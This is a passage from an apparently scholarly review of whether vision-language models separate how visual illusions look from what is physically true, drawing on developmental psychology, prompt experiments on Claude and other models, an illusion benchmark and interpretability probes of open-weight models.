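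Deák and colleagues think the main problem is the question format. Young children tend to repeat themselves when an adult asks two questions in a row with the same two possible answers. To test this, the researchers showed children pictures with nothing deceptive in them, such as a monkey holding cookies. They asked, "Does it look like a monkey or does it look like cookies?" and then "Does it have a monkey or does it have cookies?" Some children gave the same answer to both, although they presumably understood that the monkey was holding cookies. After the researchers controlled for age, scores on these questions correlated at 0.58 with scores on the deceptive objects.

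Other researchers let children answer without words. In 2000, Sapp, Lee and Muir asked three-and-a-half-year-olds to choose something to put in front of a camera for a picture of a rock, and the children correctly chose a sponge that looked like one. But the other options included a cup and an apple. Moll and Tomasello object that a child could succeed by picking the only thing that looked like a rock, without understanding that something can look like a rock and not be one.

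Moll and Tomasello designed two tests that avoid this problem. In the first, 24 three-year-olds saw pairs of objects, such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. An experimenter asked for the "real, true" chocolate and for the thing that "only looks like" chocolate. The children chose correctly 69% of the time for the first request and 62% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. In the second test, the experimenter held up the eraser, and 24 other children pointed to a chocolate bar or an ordinary eraser to show what it looked like and what it really was. They were right 64% of the time about its appearance but only 34% about what it was.

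Moll and Tomasello conclude that three-year-olds can apply "real" and "only looks like" to different objects but can't yet think of one object in both ways at once. The averages give this some support. A child who always repeated an answer would score 50% overall in either test. Children averaged about 66% in the first test, which repetition can't explain, and 49% in the second. However, the first test was also worded more clearly. It used "only looks like", which rules out real chocolate, while the second used just "looks like", which doesn't. The word "only" could explain part of the difference between the tests.

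The experiments with children suggest two simple precautions for experiments with models. Researchers can ask the appearance question and the physical question in separate conversations, so that the model has no earlier answer to repeat. They can also ask pairs of questions about ordinary pictures, like the one of the monkey. A model that fails those has a problem with paired questions, regardless of how it answers questions about illusions.

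### What someone who learned "looks" from text could mean

Suppose a speaker has never seen anything and has learned the word "looks" entirely from reading. How well the speaker can use the word depends on what the word means. A vision-language model differs from this speaker because it has also trained on pictures, but it may have learned most of its uses of "looks" from text.

A model could use "looks" epistemically without difficulty, because evidence can come in any form. Someone who has only read the weather data can say that it looks like rain. If a model uses "looks" in this way, its answer should change once it learns that someone has measured the lines and found them equal. If it still says that the left line looks longer, it isn't using "looks" epistemically, but it may be repeating a textbook's description of the illusion.

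On Sellars's account, the speaker couldn't report that a line looks longer, because it can't tell the length of anything by looking. Its sentence would be a conclusion from what it has read, like John's "blue" in the shop. A model that can compare plain lines might be able to make such a report, and the account implies a test for it. Suppose the Müller-Lyer figure prompts the claim "the left line is longer" in the model, and the model holds back only because it knows about the illusion. It should then answer "the left line" when asked which line is actually longer in a disguised version that it doesn't recognise. If it correctly calls those lines equal, it probably had no such claim to withhold. Researchers would have to test the disguised figure on people to check that the disguise hadn't weakened the illusion.

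The comparative use also allows a test. The speaker who has only read about illusions could know that the left line looks to people the way a longer line does, but couldn't compare the two cases itself, as a model can. Researchers could look for a pair of plain lines that affects the model's estimates the same way the illusion does, much as Gomez-Villa and colleagues matched colours across backgrounds. If two 300-pixel lines with fins match plain lines of 320 and 300 pixels, then the left line looks to the model the way a longer line looks, in a measurable sense. The model's appearance report can then be right or wrong about that match, regardless of what people see in the figure.

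No question about appearance can test the phenomenal use in this way. The speaker who had never seen anything could give the same answer as a person with normal sight, and could stand by it after someone measured the lines. The speaker's answer would be false, but nothing in it would show that. Shinozaki and colleagues asked models how a figure appears "subjectively to you", which invites the phenomenal use, but a model can answer by describing what people usually see.

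## Whether models answer "looks" and "is" questions differently

In October 2026, Watanabe told two of Anthropic's models the truth about a set of classical illusions and then asked how the pictures looked. The models mostly still gave the illusion answer, but they almost never gave it when asked about the physical facts. At least some current models therefore answer the two questions differently, though the reason is harder to establish.

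Earlier models distinguished "looks" from "is" questions less reliably. The LLaVA model that Mao and colleagues tested gave much the same answers whether a question mentioned pixel values or human perception. In the test by Shinozaki and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often answered the two questions differently, but sometimes did so even when the image contained no illusion. On the 28 plain control images matched to the illusions, GPT-4o got the physical question right and the appearance question wrong 17.9% of the time, and Claude 3.5 did so 25.0% of the time. An example of this error would be saying that two equal circles on an empty background are equal but appear unequal. The word "appears" may be enough to make a model report an illusion, so a good test also needs plain images.

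### Eight prompts for every picture

Watanabe wrote a program that drew 25 classical illusions from scratch. Eleven are geometric figures such as the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, and the rest involve lightness, colour, depth, apparent motion in a still picture, or outlines that people see where none exist. The program drew each illusion in a normal form, a reversed form and a control form without the inducers. It drew each form four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

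For 13 of the illusions, the model has to choose a side, such as the one with the longer line, and reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. The other 12 use a yes-or-no question, such as whether some lines look parallel, and reversing the inducers gives another version of the illusion with the same expected answer. In the Hering figure, for example, straight lines seem to bow outwards, and in the reversed version they seem to bow inwards, so they look bent in both.

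The models saw every image with eight kinds of prompt, which Watanabe calls an instruction ladder:

| Prompt | Content for a Müller-Lyer drawing |
|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | Don't be fooled by appearances. Which line looks longer? |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
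| Illusion | This is an illusion. Which line looks longer? |
| Kind | This is an illusion of length. Which line looks longer? |
| Name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Which line looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are equal. Even so, which looks longer? |

Only one of the eight is a physical question. The models had to answer with one word from a list, such as "top", "bottom" or "same", and each question began a new conversation.

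Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on, using three wordings of every prompt and 16 repetitions. This gave 115,200 answers (300 × 8 × 3 × 16) for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in total. With thinking on, reasoning before answering was optional. Haiku reasoned in 99% of cases and Sonnet in only 31%, so Sonnet mostly answered without reasoning in both of its settings.

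### Counting answers that follow the picture

The simple share of illusion answers can mislead. "Even so, which looks longer?" practically invites the model to name a side, and a model that always prefers "top" will often name the illusion side by luck. For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore uses a measure called D:

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

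The count combines normal and reversed drawings. Suppose there are 100 drawings with the spreading fins on the top line and 100 with them on the bottom line. A model that always answers "top" names the illusion side in the first 100 and the other side in the second 100, so D = 100 / 200 = 0.5. A model that names the illusion side in 90 drawings of each kind gets D = 180 / 200 = 0.9. A value well below 0.5 means the answers consistently go against the illusion.

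D leaves out every "same" answer, so it measures direction but not frequency. A model that answers "same" 198 times and names the illusion side twice has a D of 1. Watanabe counts an illusion as having an effect that follows the picture only if at least 10% of answers name a side and the 95% confidence interval for D lies above 0.5.

The yes-or-no figures need a different measure, which Watanabe calls the stimulus effect. It is the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed drawings minus the share on the control images. If a model reports bent lines in 90% of the Hering drawings and 10% of the controls, the stimulus effect is 0.8. If it reports them in 95% of both, the effect is zero, and the model is probably reacting to the general shape of the figure. For this measure, the confidence interval has to lie above zero.

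### Results for the two kinds of question

The table gives Watanabe's main results. The value of D for Sonnet without thinking is the average over the 13 two-sided figures.

| Setting | Illusion answers to the physical question | Illusion answers about appearance, after the truth | D, after the truth | Illusions with an effect that follows the picture, after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
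| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Asking the physical question nearly eliminated illusion answers, but giving the models the true answer alongside an appearance question did not. Telling them that the picture was an illusion, or giving its kind or name, made no difference either. So for most of these answers, the models were not using "looks" in the epistemic sense.

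The warning not to be fooled was the only addition that made models give fewer illusion answers when asked about appearance, and it worked best when thinking was turned on. This is odd, because a warning doesn't change how a line looks. The models may have treated the warning as a request for the physical truth, even though the question was still about appearance.

The high percentages for prompts that state the true answer exaggerate the effect. In the Jastrow figure, two identical curved shapes lie one above the other, and the lower one looks bigger. Haiku with thinking never named a side when asked the neutral question about this figure. It did name sides when the prompt included the true answer and the words "even so", but only 54% of those answers named the illusion side. The wording produced answers that barely depended on the picture. Haiku without thinking had the same problem on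 most of the two-sided figures, which is why its D is only 0.55 despite its 71%.

Sonnet's average D of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) combines near-perfect results on some illusions with chance-level results on others. For the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, simultaneous-contrast and colour-contrast figures, D was 1.00 with or without thinking, both before and after the truth. For the Ponzo and vertical-horizontal figures, D was close to 0.5 after the truth, which is what a fixed preference for one position would produce. For twelve illusions, including the checker-shadow figure, the effect followed the picture in every setting except Haiku without thinking.

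When the two lines or circles in the control images were equal and had nothing around them, the models nearly always answered "same" to the neutral question, so the word "looks" was not enough to make them report a difference. When the controls contained a real difference of 10%, the models chose the larger side in 99% to 100% of cases, except for Haiku without thinking, which did so in 77%. So for most figures, an inability to detect small differences doesn't explain the "same" answers to the physical question.

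### Motion and triangles in the control images

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even to control versions without the illusion. The Fraser spiral is a set of concentric circles that people see as a spiral, and the models still called it a spiral after Watanabe had removed the twisted pattern that causes the illusion. They also reported movement in the controls for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, two still pictures that seem to move. In all four settings, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls for these three figures in 94% to 100% of cases.

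In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with wedges cut out of them seem to form the corners of a white triangle. In the control, the wedges face outwards and people don't see a triangle, but the models reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. Sonnet reported one more often for the controls than for the illusion. The natural explanation is that the models recognized the figure, but that doesn't explain Sonnet's higher rate for the controls.

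These results don't show that the models lack a visual effect for these figures. If a model reports movement in nearly every control, the stimulus effect can't rise much above zero, however the model processes the real illusion.

The fifth figure is the rotating snakes, a still picture of coloured discs that seem to turn. The models reported rotation in 92% to 100% of the controls, but the direction they named was more informative. The direction people see depends on the order of light and dark areas. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the drawing. Sonnet with thinking named the direction people would see in nearly every case (D = 0.99 for the neutral question). Without thinking, its D on the same question was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.94 once the truth had been stated.

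### A false fact in the prompt

In the false-fact condition, the prompt always favoured the side opposite the illusion. The models mostly named the illusion side anyway, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. To see how the models treat a false statement when there is no illusion, Watanabe also added one to the control images, with the false side chosen at random.

On the controls, Sonnet followed the false statement in 84% of the answers that named a side. If it had done so as often on the illusions, D would have been about 0.16. Something in the illusion drawings therefore made Sonnet less likely to follow the statement.

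Haiku without thinking did the reverse on the controls, where 69% of the time it named the side that the prompt had not favoured. It may have read "even so" as a hint that the answer was the other side. On the illusions, the other side is always the illusion side, so this habit alone could produce much of Haiku's high D.

Sonnet's result could reflect a visual bias, but it could also reflect recall. A model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure may rely on what it learned about the illusion in training over a sentence in the prompt. Two plain lines give it no illusion to recall, so it may be more likely to follow the sentence.

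### The model could be applying a rule

On many of the figures, Sonnet's answers switched sides when the inducers did, so the simplest version of the recall view fails for those figures. But the model could have learned a rule, such as "the line with outward fins looks longer", and applied it to new or reversed drawings, as long as it could detect which line had which fins.

Shinozaki and colleagues raised this objection about the Ebbinghaus figure. Applying it to the instruction ladder is an inference, but the rule would explain the main results. A model that had learned the rule would name the correct illusion side in both versions, keep doing so after being given the true answer, and still answer "same" to the physical question.

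The split between models' answers to the two questions resembles the way people still see an illusion after they know it is one. But Watanabe also cautions that the split may just as well reflect what models have learned about how people describe such figures. The data can't separate these explanations.

There is direct evidence that models contain more information about illusions than their own judgements show. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) used quick choices that 256 people had made about ten types of illusion, and regenerated the pictures for three models. Chen measured the illusion effect as the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help. The models also had to estimate what percentage of adults would choose each option.

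| Model | Effect in its own answers, as a share of people's | Effect in its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

The estimates were also much better than the models' own answers at identifying which pictures mislead people, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 compared with 0.10 to 0.30. So a model can predict an illusion in a particular drawing while being almost unaffected by it. Sonnet 5.5 could be making such a prediction whenever a question contains the word "looks". Chen didn't test Sonnet or ask how the pictures looked to the models, so this remains a suspicion, though a fairly strong one.

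A change of wording can also make a model's answers show the illusion. When Chen instructed Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human effect. Chen attributes the increase to the model recalling a known effect, not to a change in what it perceives. But similar instructions barely changed the answers of Opus and GPT-6 Sol.

On the instruction ladder, thinking raised Haiku's D after the truth from 0.55 to 0.77. People don't need to reason before one line looks longer to them, so Haiku may have been working out the expected answer. The same may be true of the rotating snakes, because a model that receives one still image has no obvious way to misperceive motion but could apply a rule to the order of light and dark areas. However, Sonnet had a D of 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure without thinking. This doesn't settle the question, because Sonnet could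 have applied a rule within its layers without writing anything down.

The Ponzo result counts slightly against the rule explanation. A model that applied the rule (the line nearer the narrow end of the converging lines looks longer) should get the direction right even if the drawing barely fools people, but Sonnet performed at chance. A real visual bias might be weak if the drawing produces only a weak illusion. Watanabe tested no people, and the version that Shinozaki and colleagues drew failed to fool most of the people they tested. But models' knowledge of illusions is uneven. In Chen's test, Gemini and GPT-6 Sol estimated almost no effect for the Poggendorff figure, which misleads people strongly.

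A simple measuring error is a third possible explanation. Chen found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Müller-Lyer effect 99% as large as people's, but only the outward fins misled it, while both kinds of fins mislead people. When Chen asked for the lengths in pixels, the model added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin. Moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as line. A model that did this would always favour the line with the outward fins, and its D would be 1.00.

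Sonnet's correct physical answers make this less likely in its case, unless it uses knowledge that the lines are equal to correct its measurement. The ladder can't rule out such a correction, because the real 10% differences appear only in drawings without inducers. A model that answered "same" to the physical question whenever a drawing had fins would get every two-line Müller-Lyer illusion right. Sun and colleagues found that earlier models failed on figures with both inducers and a real difference, the combination missing from the ladder. Chen's pictures come closer to that combination, since each comparison has a right answer and the surroundings may mislead. But the task was to pick the longer line or larger disc, so it didn't test whether a model would default to "same".

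Watanabe and colleagues showed five models a figure with no famous name and asked a physical question about it, namely which of 11 dots a slanted line would hit if extended. When the models counted from the top, only 2 of 299 answers were right. The comparison with Sonnet 5.5 is imperfect, because these were older models and extending a line is harder than comparing two lines. Still, the contrast suggests that some of models' accuracy on classical illusions may come from having read about them.

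In that experiment, unlike in the instruction ladder, giving Qwen2.5-VL-32B the correct answer (dot 1) worked, moving its average answer from dot 5.45 to dot 1.35. The two results are consistent, because someone who learns where a line goes has a reason to change their answer about where it goes, but not about how it looks.

### Everyday scenes that look like something else

Models can also get physical questions wrong in ordinary photographs. In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study what they call situational illusions, real scenes that look like something they are not. In one photograph, an upright mug full of milk looks upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. A model that has to put a straw in the mug may plan to flip the mug over first, which would spill the milk.

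Their benchmark, MSIBench, contains 904 photographs from websites such as Reddit and from an earlier illusion dataset. Models answered true-or-false and open questions about every photograph. For 107 of them, the models also had to write a plan of two to six steps, as with the straw. The table shows how often the models failed.

| Model | True or false | Open questions | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|
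| Closed models, average | 37.4% | 38.4% | 55.3% |
| Open-weight models, average | 45.6% | 51.6% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 49.5% | 56.1% |

Failing half of the true-or-false questions is about as good as guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead calls for some caution, because another Gemini model drafted the questions and marked the open answers and plans. But Gemini 3.5 Flash also led on the true-or-false questions, which needed no judge. More reasoning improved some models' scores by a few points but made Gemini slightly worse on all three tasks.

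Yang and colleagues put a description of the illusion before half of the true-or-false and open questions. This lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 3.5 points on both kinds of question. The closed models' accuracy fell by about 2 points on the true-or-false questions and rose by about 1 point on the open questions.

Of the errors by Grok 4.1 Fast with thinking, 46% began with a missed detail. In one photograph, the model overlooked a second cat in the background and mistook the second cat's ear for part of the first cat's fur. In another 34%, the model saw the relevant details but connected them wrongly, for example by mistaking a shadow on a hippo for black straps. In the remaining errors, it misjudged the layout of the whole scene, often because the photograph was rotated or taken from an unusual angle.

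As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues prompted models to inspect the visual evidence, work out how the objects relate to each other, and only then decide on the physical state of the scene. This raised average accuracy by 9.6 points for three closed models and 2.8 points for three open-weight ones. GPT-5.5 gained the most, at 15.8 points. As a second remedy, the researchers further trained five open-weight models to locate objects, describe scenes and plan actions. Their accuracy on photographs outside the training set rose by 15.2 points on average. Of the 1,000 training images, 600 came from MSIBench, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with this kind of photograph.

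All of these tasks test whether a model can infer what is really there, not whether it can report how things look. A model that wrongly answers "the mug is upside down" may still have described accurately how the photograph looks. If a model correctly answers "the mug is upright", researchers would have to ask separately which way up the mug looks to it. Similarly, Sonnet's correct answers about the lengths of the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure don't show whether its reports of how the lines look are accurate.

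The two failures also need different remedies. Telling a model to look more carefully can correct a mistake about reality, because a photograph of the mug contains evidence about its position, such as the rim and the handle. The same instruction could make an appearance report less accurate by leading the model to describe how things are instead of how they look. The warning in Watanabe's ladder may have had this effect, since it reduced illusion answers to a question that was still about appearance, though that change would help a robot handling a straw.

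Some situational illusions also fade once the viewer understands the scene, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion. The mug, for example, may look upright once a viewer notices the milk. Anyone asking how such a photograph looks would have to specify whether they mean at first glance or after the viewer has worked out the scene.

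## Whether the true and the illusory value are both present inside the model

Watanabe found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 can say both that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer and that the two lines are equal. The model may have two separate estimates of the lengths and use a different one for each question, or it may have a single estimate and a learned rule about fins. Outside researchers can't read Sonnet's activations to find out which is true, so the evidence comes from open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

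The most detailed study of this kind used the Watanabe illusion, the figure with a slanted line and a column of 11 dots. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a Qwen model first arrives at the right dot and then replaces it with the one a person would choose. If so, the true and illusory values both occur inside the model, though perhaps not at the same time.

### People's and models' answers to the Watanabe illusion

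The drawing is a wide rectangle with a circle in its lower left corner. Inside the circle, a short line rises at 23.5 degrees from the horizontal. The dots run down the right edge, and the line would pass through the top dot if extended.

Watanabe and colleagues asked 131 people online which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. Counting from the top, they chose dot 4.65 on average, and only six chose the top dot. This is probably because the line looks flatter than it is. Bouma and Andriessen reported in 1968 that people see nearly horizontal segments as closer to horizontal than they are.

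Five models then answered the same two questions about 60 times each. The table's last column converts the answers counted from the bottom into positions counted from the top.

| Observer | Average answer, from the top | Average answer, from the bottom | Second answer as a position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
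| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 |

All five models erred in the same direction as people, but this is weak evidence of a shared bias because the right dot is at the end of the column, so every wrong answer has to be too low. A model that picked dots at random would average dot 6 and err in the human direction about ten times out of eleven. The researchers recommend that future experiments put the right dot in the middle of the column, but they don't mention that guessing here would produce errors in the same direction as the illusion.

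Counting from both ends gives a better test, because an observer who has settled on one dot should name the same dot both times. Gemini's averages fit this, at about dot 7. Sonnet 4.6 answered about "4" from either end, which refers to dots about four places apart. Both Qwen models answered about "5" each time. A model that always answered "5" regardless of the image would produce much the same averages, so the answers from Sonnet and the Qwen models may reflect a bias toward certain numbers more than a location in the picture.

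People's two answers also differ, by about one dot. Watanabe and colleagues treat the similar difference in the Qwen models as another similarity to people. A tendency to answer "5" would also produce that difference.

GPT-5.5's two answers are harder to explain away. They were well below the middle dot, so neither a bias towards the middle nor a preference for one number accounts for both. The model may judge the line to be much flatter than people do, since its error was about twice theirs. In an informal demonstration, the researchers also asked ChatGPT to redraw the figure with a star on the dot that the line would hit, and the star appeared near dot 6. This is some evidence against a number preference because the task needed no counting, but it was a single image and dot 6 is the exact middle.

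### What probes recovered from the vision encoder

Watanabe and colleagues next examined the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They drew 68 variants of the figure, with the line at 17 angles, and trained linear probes on the vision encoder's output. They trained each probe on 67 of the images and then used it to make a prediction for the remaining one.

The probe recovered the angle from the encoder's last layer with an average error of 2.23 degrees, and it accounted for 98.5% of the variation in angle between images (R² of 0.985). It did almost as well on the image tokens that the language model receives (R² of 0.981). Another probe recovered which dot the line pointed to, with an average error of 0.61 dots.

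To compare the encoder with the model's behaviour, the researchers use a slightly larger probe error of 0.71 dots. Qwen's answers were wrong by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom, about six to eight times the probe error. The researchers infer that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the bias enters later, in the language model.

The probes show that the encoder's output contains enough information to find the right dot. The ratio is less meaningful, because the probe's error is an average over 68 drawings, while the model's error comes from one drawing with the right answer at the end of the column. A model that always answered "6" would be five dots off on this drawing but exactly right on one whose line pointed to the middle.

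The probes also can't rule out a bias in the encoder. Suppose the encoder represented every line as 20% flatter than it is. A probe trained on the true angles would learn to scale the encoder's values up by a quarter, and would recover the angles perfectly even though the encoder's own value was wrong in every drawing. To detect such a distortion, researchers would need to train the probe on lines that people judge correctly and then apply it, without retraining it, to lines that people misjudge.

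### The digit "1" in the middle layers

The argument that an answer is overwritten depends mainly on the logit lens. The researchers showed Qwen the figure and wrote the opening words of its reply, such as "The line would hit the". They then read off the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 at the last of those words in each of the language model's 64 layers.

They used four openings, two of which called for a visual judgement:

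| Opening of the reply | Digit favoured in the middle layers | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "The number five is the" | 5 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

With the two openings about the line, the probability of "1" rose steeply between about layers 35 and 45 and peaked at 0.4 to 0.5, higher than that of any other digit. It fell after layer 45, and by the last layer the probability had spread over several digits centred on "5". With the opening about the topmost dot, "1" remained the most probable digit through the last layer. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model forms the correct answer in its middle layers, and that its late layers change the answer to match human reports when the task is a visual judgement.

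The paper doesn't discuss a simpler possibility, that "1" may just be the middle layers' default output before they represent a specific number. Counting normally starts at 1, and "the" is often followed by "1st". The other two openings don't rule this out, because each supplies its own answer. "The topmost dot is the" leads to "1" even without the picture, and "The number five is the" contains the digit it leads to. So it is unclear whether the "1" in the middle layers came from the slant of the line.

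Testing the model on a line that points to dot 7 would help to show whether "1" is a default answer. If "7" rose in the middle layers and then gave way to a lower dot, the model would have computed the right answer and then lost it. If "1" rose again, it would be a default. Watanabe and colleagues used drawings with other angles for their probes, but their logit-lens results are for a figure whose right answer is "1".

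Watanabe and colleagues concede that they tested behaviour on only one figure and examined the activations of only one model, and that nobody knows how the bias changes with the angle of the line. The objections about guessing, favourite numbers, a distorted encoder and "1" as a default are inferences from their methods and data, and the paper does not list them as limitations.

### Prompts that left the answer unchanged

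Watanabe and colleagues also tried to change Qwen's answer. They asked it to count from the top and added one sentence to the question, running 20 trials of each version.

| Added to the question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.45 |
| The figure is the Watanabe illusion | 5.35 |
| The figure contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| Ignore prior knowledge and use the pixel-level geometry | 5.20 |
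| First describe the line's slope | 5.10 |
| An irrelevant remark about a quiet library | 5.55 |
| Lines in such figures typically hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| The correct answer is the top dot | 1.35 |

In a larger test, one of 390 short descriptions came before the question. Some described the model as someone else, such as an architect or a hunter with exceptional eyesight. Others placed it in dense fog or zero gravity, or described an everyday scene such as waiting for a train. The average answer was 5.52 without a description and stayed between 5.52 and 6.40 in every condition.

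The researchers compare this to how people still see an illusion after they know about it. The comparison would be more convincing if Qwen could do the task on easier figures. A model that could not extend a line at all would be just as unaffected by these prompts, because being told that it is an architect doesn't help it work out where a line goes. The only two additions that clearly changed the answer contained information about which dot was right.

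The request to use pixel geometry also conflicted with the opening of the prompt, which in every version told the model to answer from its "visual impression alone", without measuring. Qwen may have followed that earlier instruction instead, so this version isn't a clean test of whether the model could use the geometry.

### True and familiar values in the same model

Pictures that conflict with common knowledge give better evidence that a model can contain two competing values. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with three legs, each paired with an unaltered version. Out of 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones.

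Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network at each layer to predict the correct count from the activations. They then applied these probes to altered pictures for which the model had given the familiar count, such as "two" for the ostrich. In 49.8% of these failures, at least one middle-layer probe that was more than 90% accurate on other pictures gave the true count a probability above one half. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B model. In later layers, the familiar count replaced the true one.

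This resembles the pattern Watanabe and colleagues describe, and it avoids the default-digit problem because the true count varies between pictures. To test whether the model uses the true count in the middle layers, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on an ordinary picture and replaced the activations at the prompt's last position with those from the picture's altered partner. They measured how far this moved the model towards the altered picture's true count.

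Replacing the activations in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The shift rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, mostly because of that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the output. These are differences in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Replacing the activations at the end must produce the full effect, because no later step can change the result. The full effect is small because the model usually gave the familiar count for both pictures. The middle layers' weak influence on the answer is more informative, because the true count was often readable there.

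Even that result is limited, because Zhou and colleagues replaced activations at only one position, and information about the legs could still reach the answer later from the image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that replacing the activations across the whole input changed 60–84% of answers from what the picture shows to what is usually true.

When models make errors on ordinary pictures, their activations also contain traces of the right answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four models on simple pictures of one to nine objects. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the true count and the other to predict the count the model would give. This design is useful for studying illusions because a probe for the true value alone can't show whether the illusory value is also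 present.

Most of the probes worked well. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer, and the probes for the two relied on different directions in the activations. El-Shangiti and colleagues then pushed the activations away from the direction for the model's wrong count and towards the one for the true count. Accuracy rose on all four sets of pictures, whereas pushing in random directions lowered it.

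The researchers had to know the right count to choose the direction, so the intervention partly supplied the answer, much as telling Qwen that the line hits dot 1 did. The result shows that the direction can influence the model's answer, but not that the model already had the right count in a form it could have used.

In all these experiments the competing value is either a familiar fact or a mistake, not how the picture looks. An ostrich with three legs doesn't look as if it has two. A model could contain both "three" and "two" for that picture, the first from the image and the second from what it has learned about ostriches. For an illusion, the false value would have to come from the model's processing of the picture.

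### One picture and two questions

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, come closest to the comparison an illusion study needs. They showed five models 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. For each picture, they asked separately what colour the object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. The picture stayed the same for both questions, so any difference in the activations had to come from the question.

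The models were good at naming the colour shown, but when asked for the usual colour, their accuracy on these pictures was only 17.7% to 55.7%. They often answered "blue" to this question too. For the internal tests, Lietzow and colleagues used only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly.

They then copied activations from the run with one question into the run with the other. The choice between the two colours formed in the second half of the network and depended heavily on a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Switching off these heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour shown. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The models apparently answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from general knowledge.

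Zhou and colleagues found the reverse for counting, where models usually gave the familiar answer even though the question was about the picture. The difference may be due to how easy the feature is to see, since a blue strawberry is blue all over and a third leg is a small detail.

The same method would work with "looks" and "is" questions about one illusion. If the two questions drew on different estimates, copying activations between the runs should reveal where the model selects between them. Even then, the two answers could come from different sources, as in the strawberry experiment, where one comes from the picture and the other from memory. The model might answer one question by measuring the Müller-Lyer lines and the other by recalling what textbooks say about them.

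### Visual information that language models fail to use

A model can answer wrongly about a picture even when its vision encoder supplied the right information. Several studies have found this on tasks that don't involve illusions. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The models did much worse than their encoders, and sometimes little better than chance.

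*Hidden in plain sight* reports that visual information remained accessible throughout the language model. Better prompts helped only a little. Training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or the projector further, which suggests that the main problem is how the language model uses the visual information.

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for the unused information at the positions of the image tokens. They read it from the "values", the vectors that attention copies from those positions when the model processes the text. One of their tests asked which of two pictures shared its artistic style with a third. The model was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a simple comparison of the values was right 81.1% of the time. On 33.3% of all the questions, the comparison was right and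 the model was wrong.

The gap was smaller on other tasks. The values were right but the model was wrong on 18.5% of questions about visual similarity and 7.5% of those about matching points. In LLaVA-OneVision, the information needed to separate objects from their background built up gradually over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then dropped steeply. Liu and colleagues think the later layers shift towards producing text. This result differs somewhat from Fu and colleagues' result, though the two groups used different readouts and tasks.

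Liu and colleagues also explain that the picture usually comes before the question, and that each position can draw only on earlier ones. The vectors at the image tokens are therefore identical whether the model then reads "Which looks longer?" or "Which is actually longer?" If a model has two estimates of a line's length, either both are present at the image tokens or the model computes at least one of them after reading the question.

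*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that a model's deeper layers often attend to the part of the picture that contains the answer even when the model answers wrongly. This is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a model can attend to the right place without extracting the right value from it.

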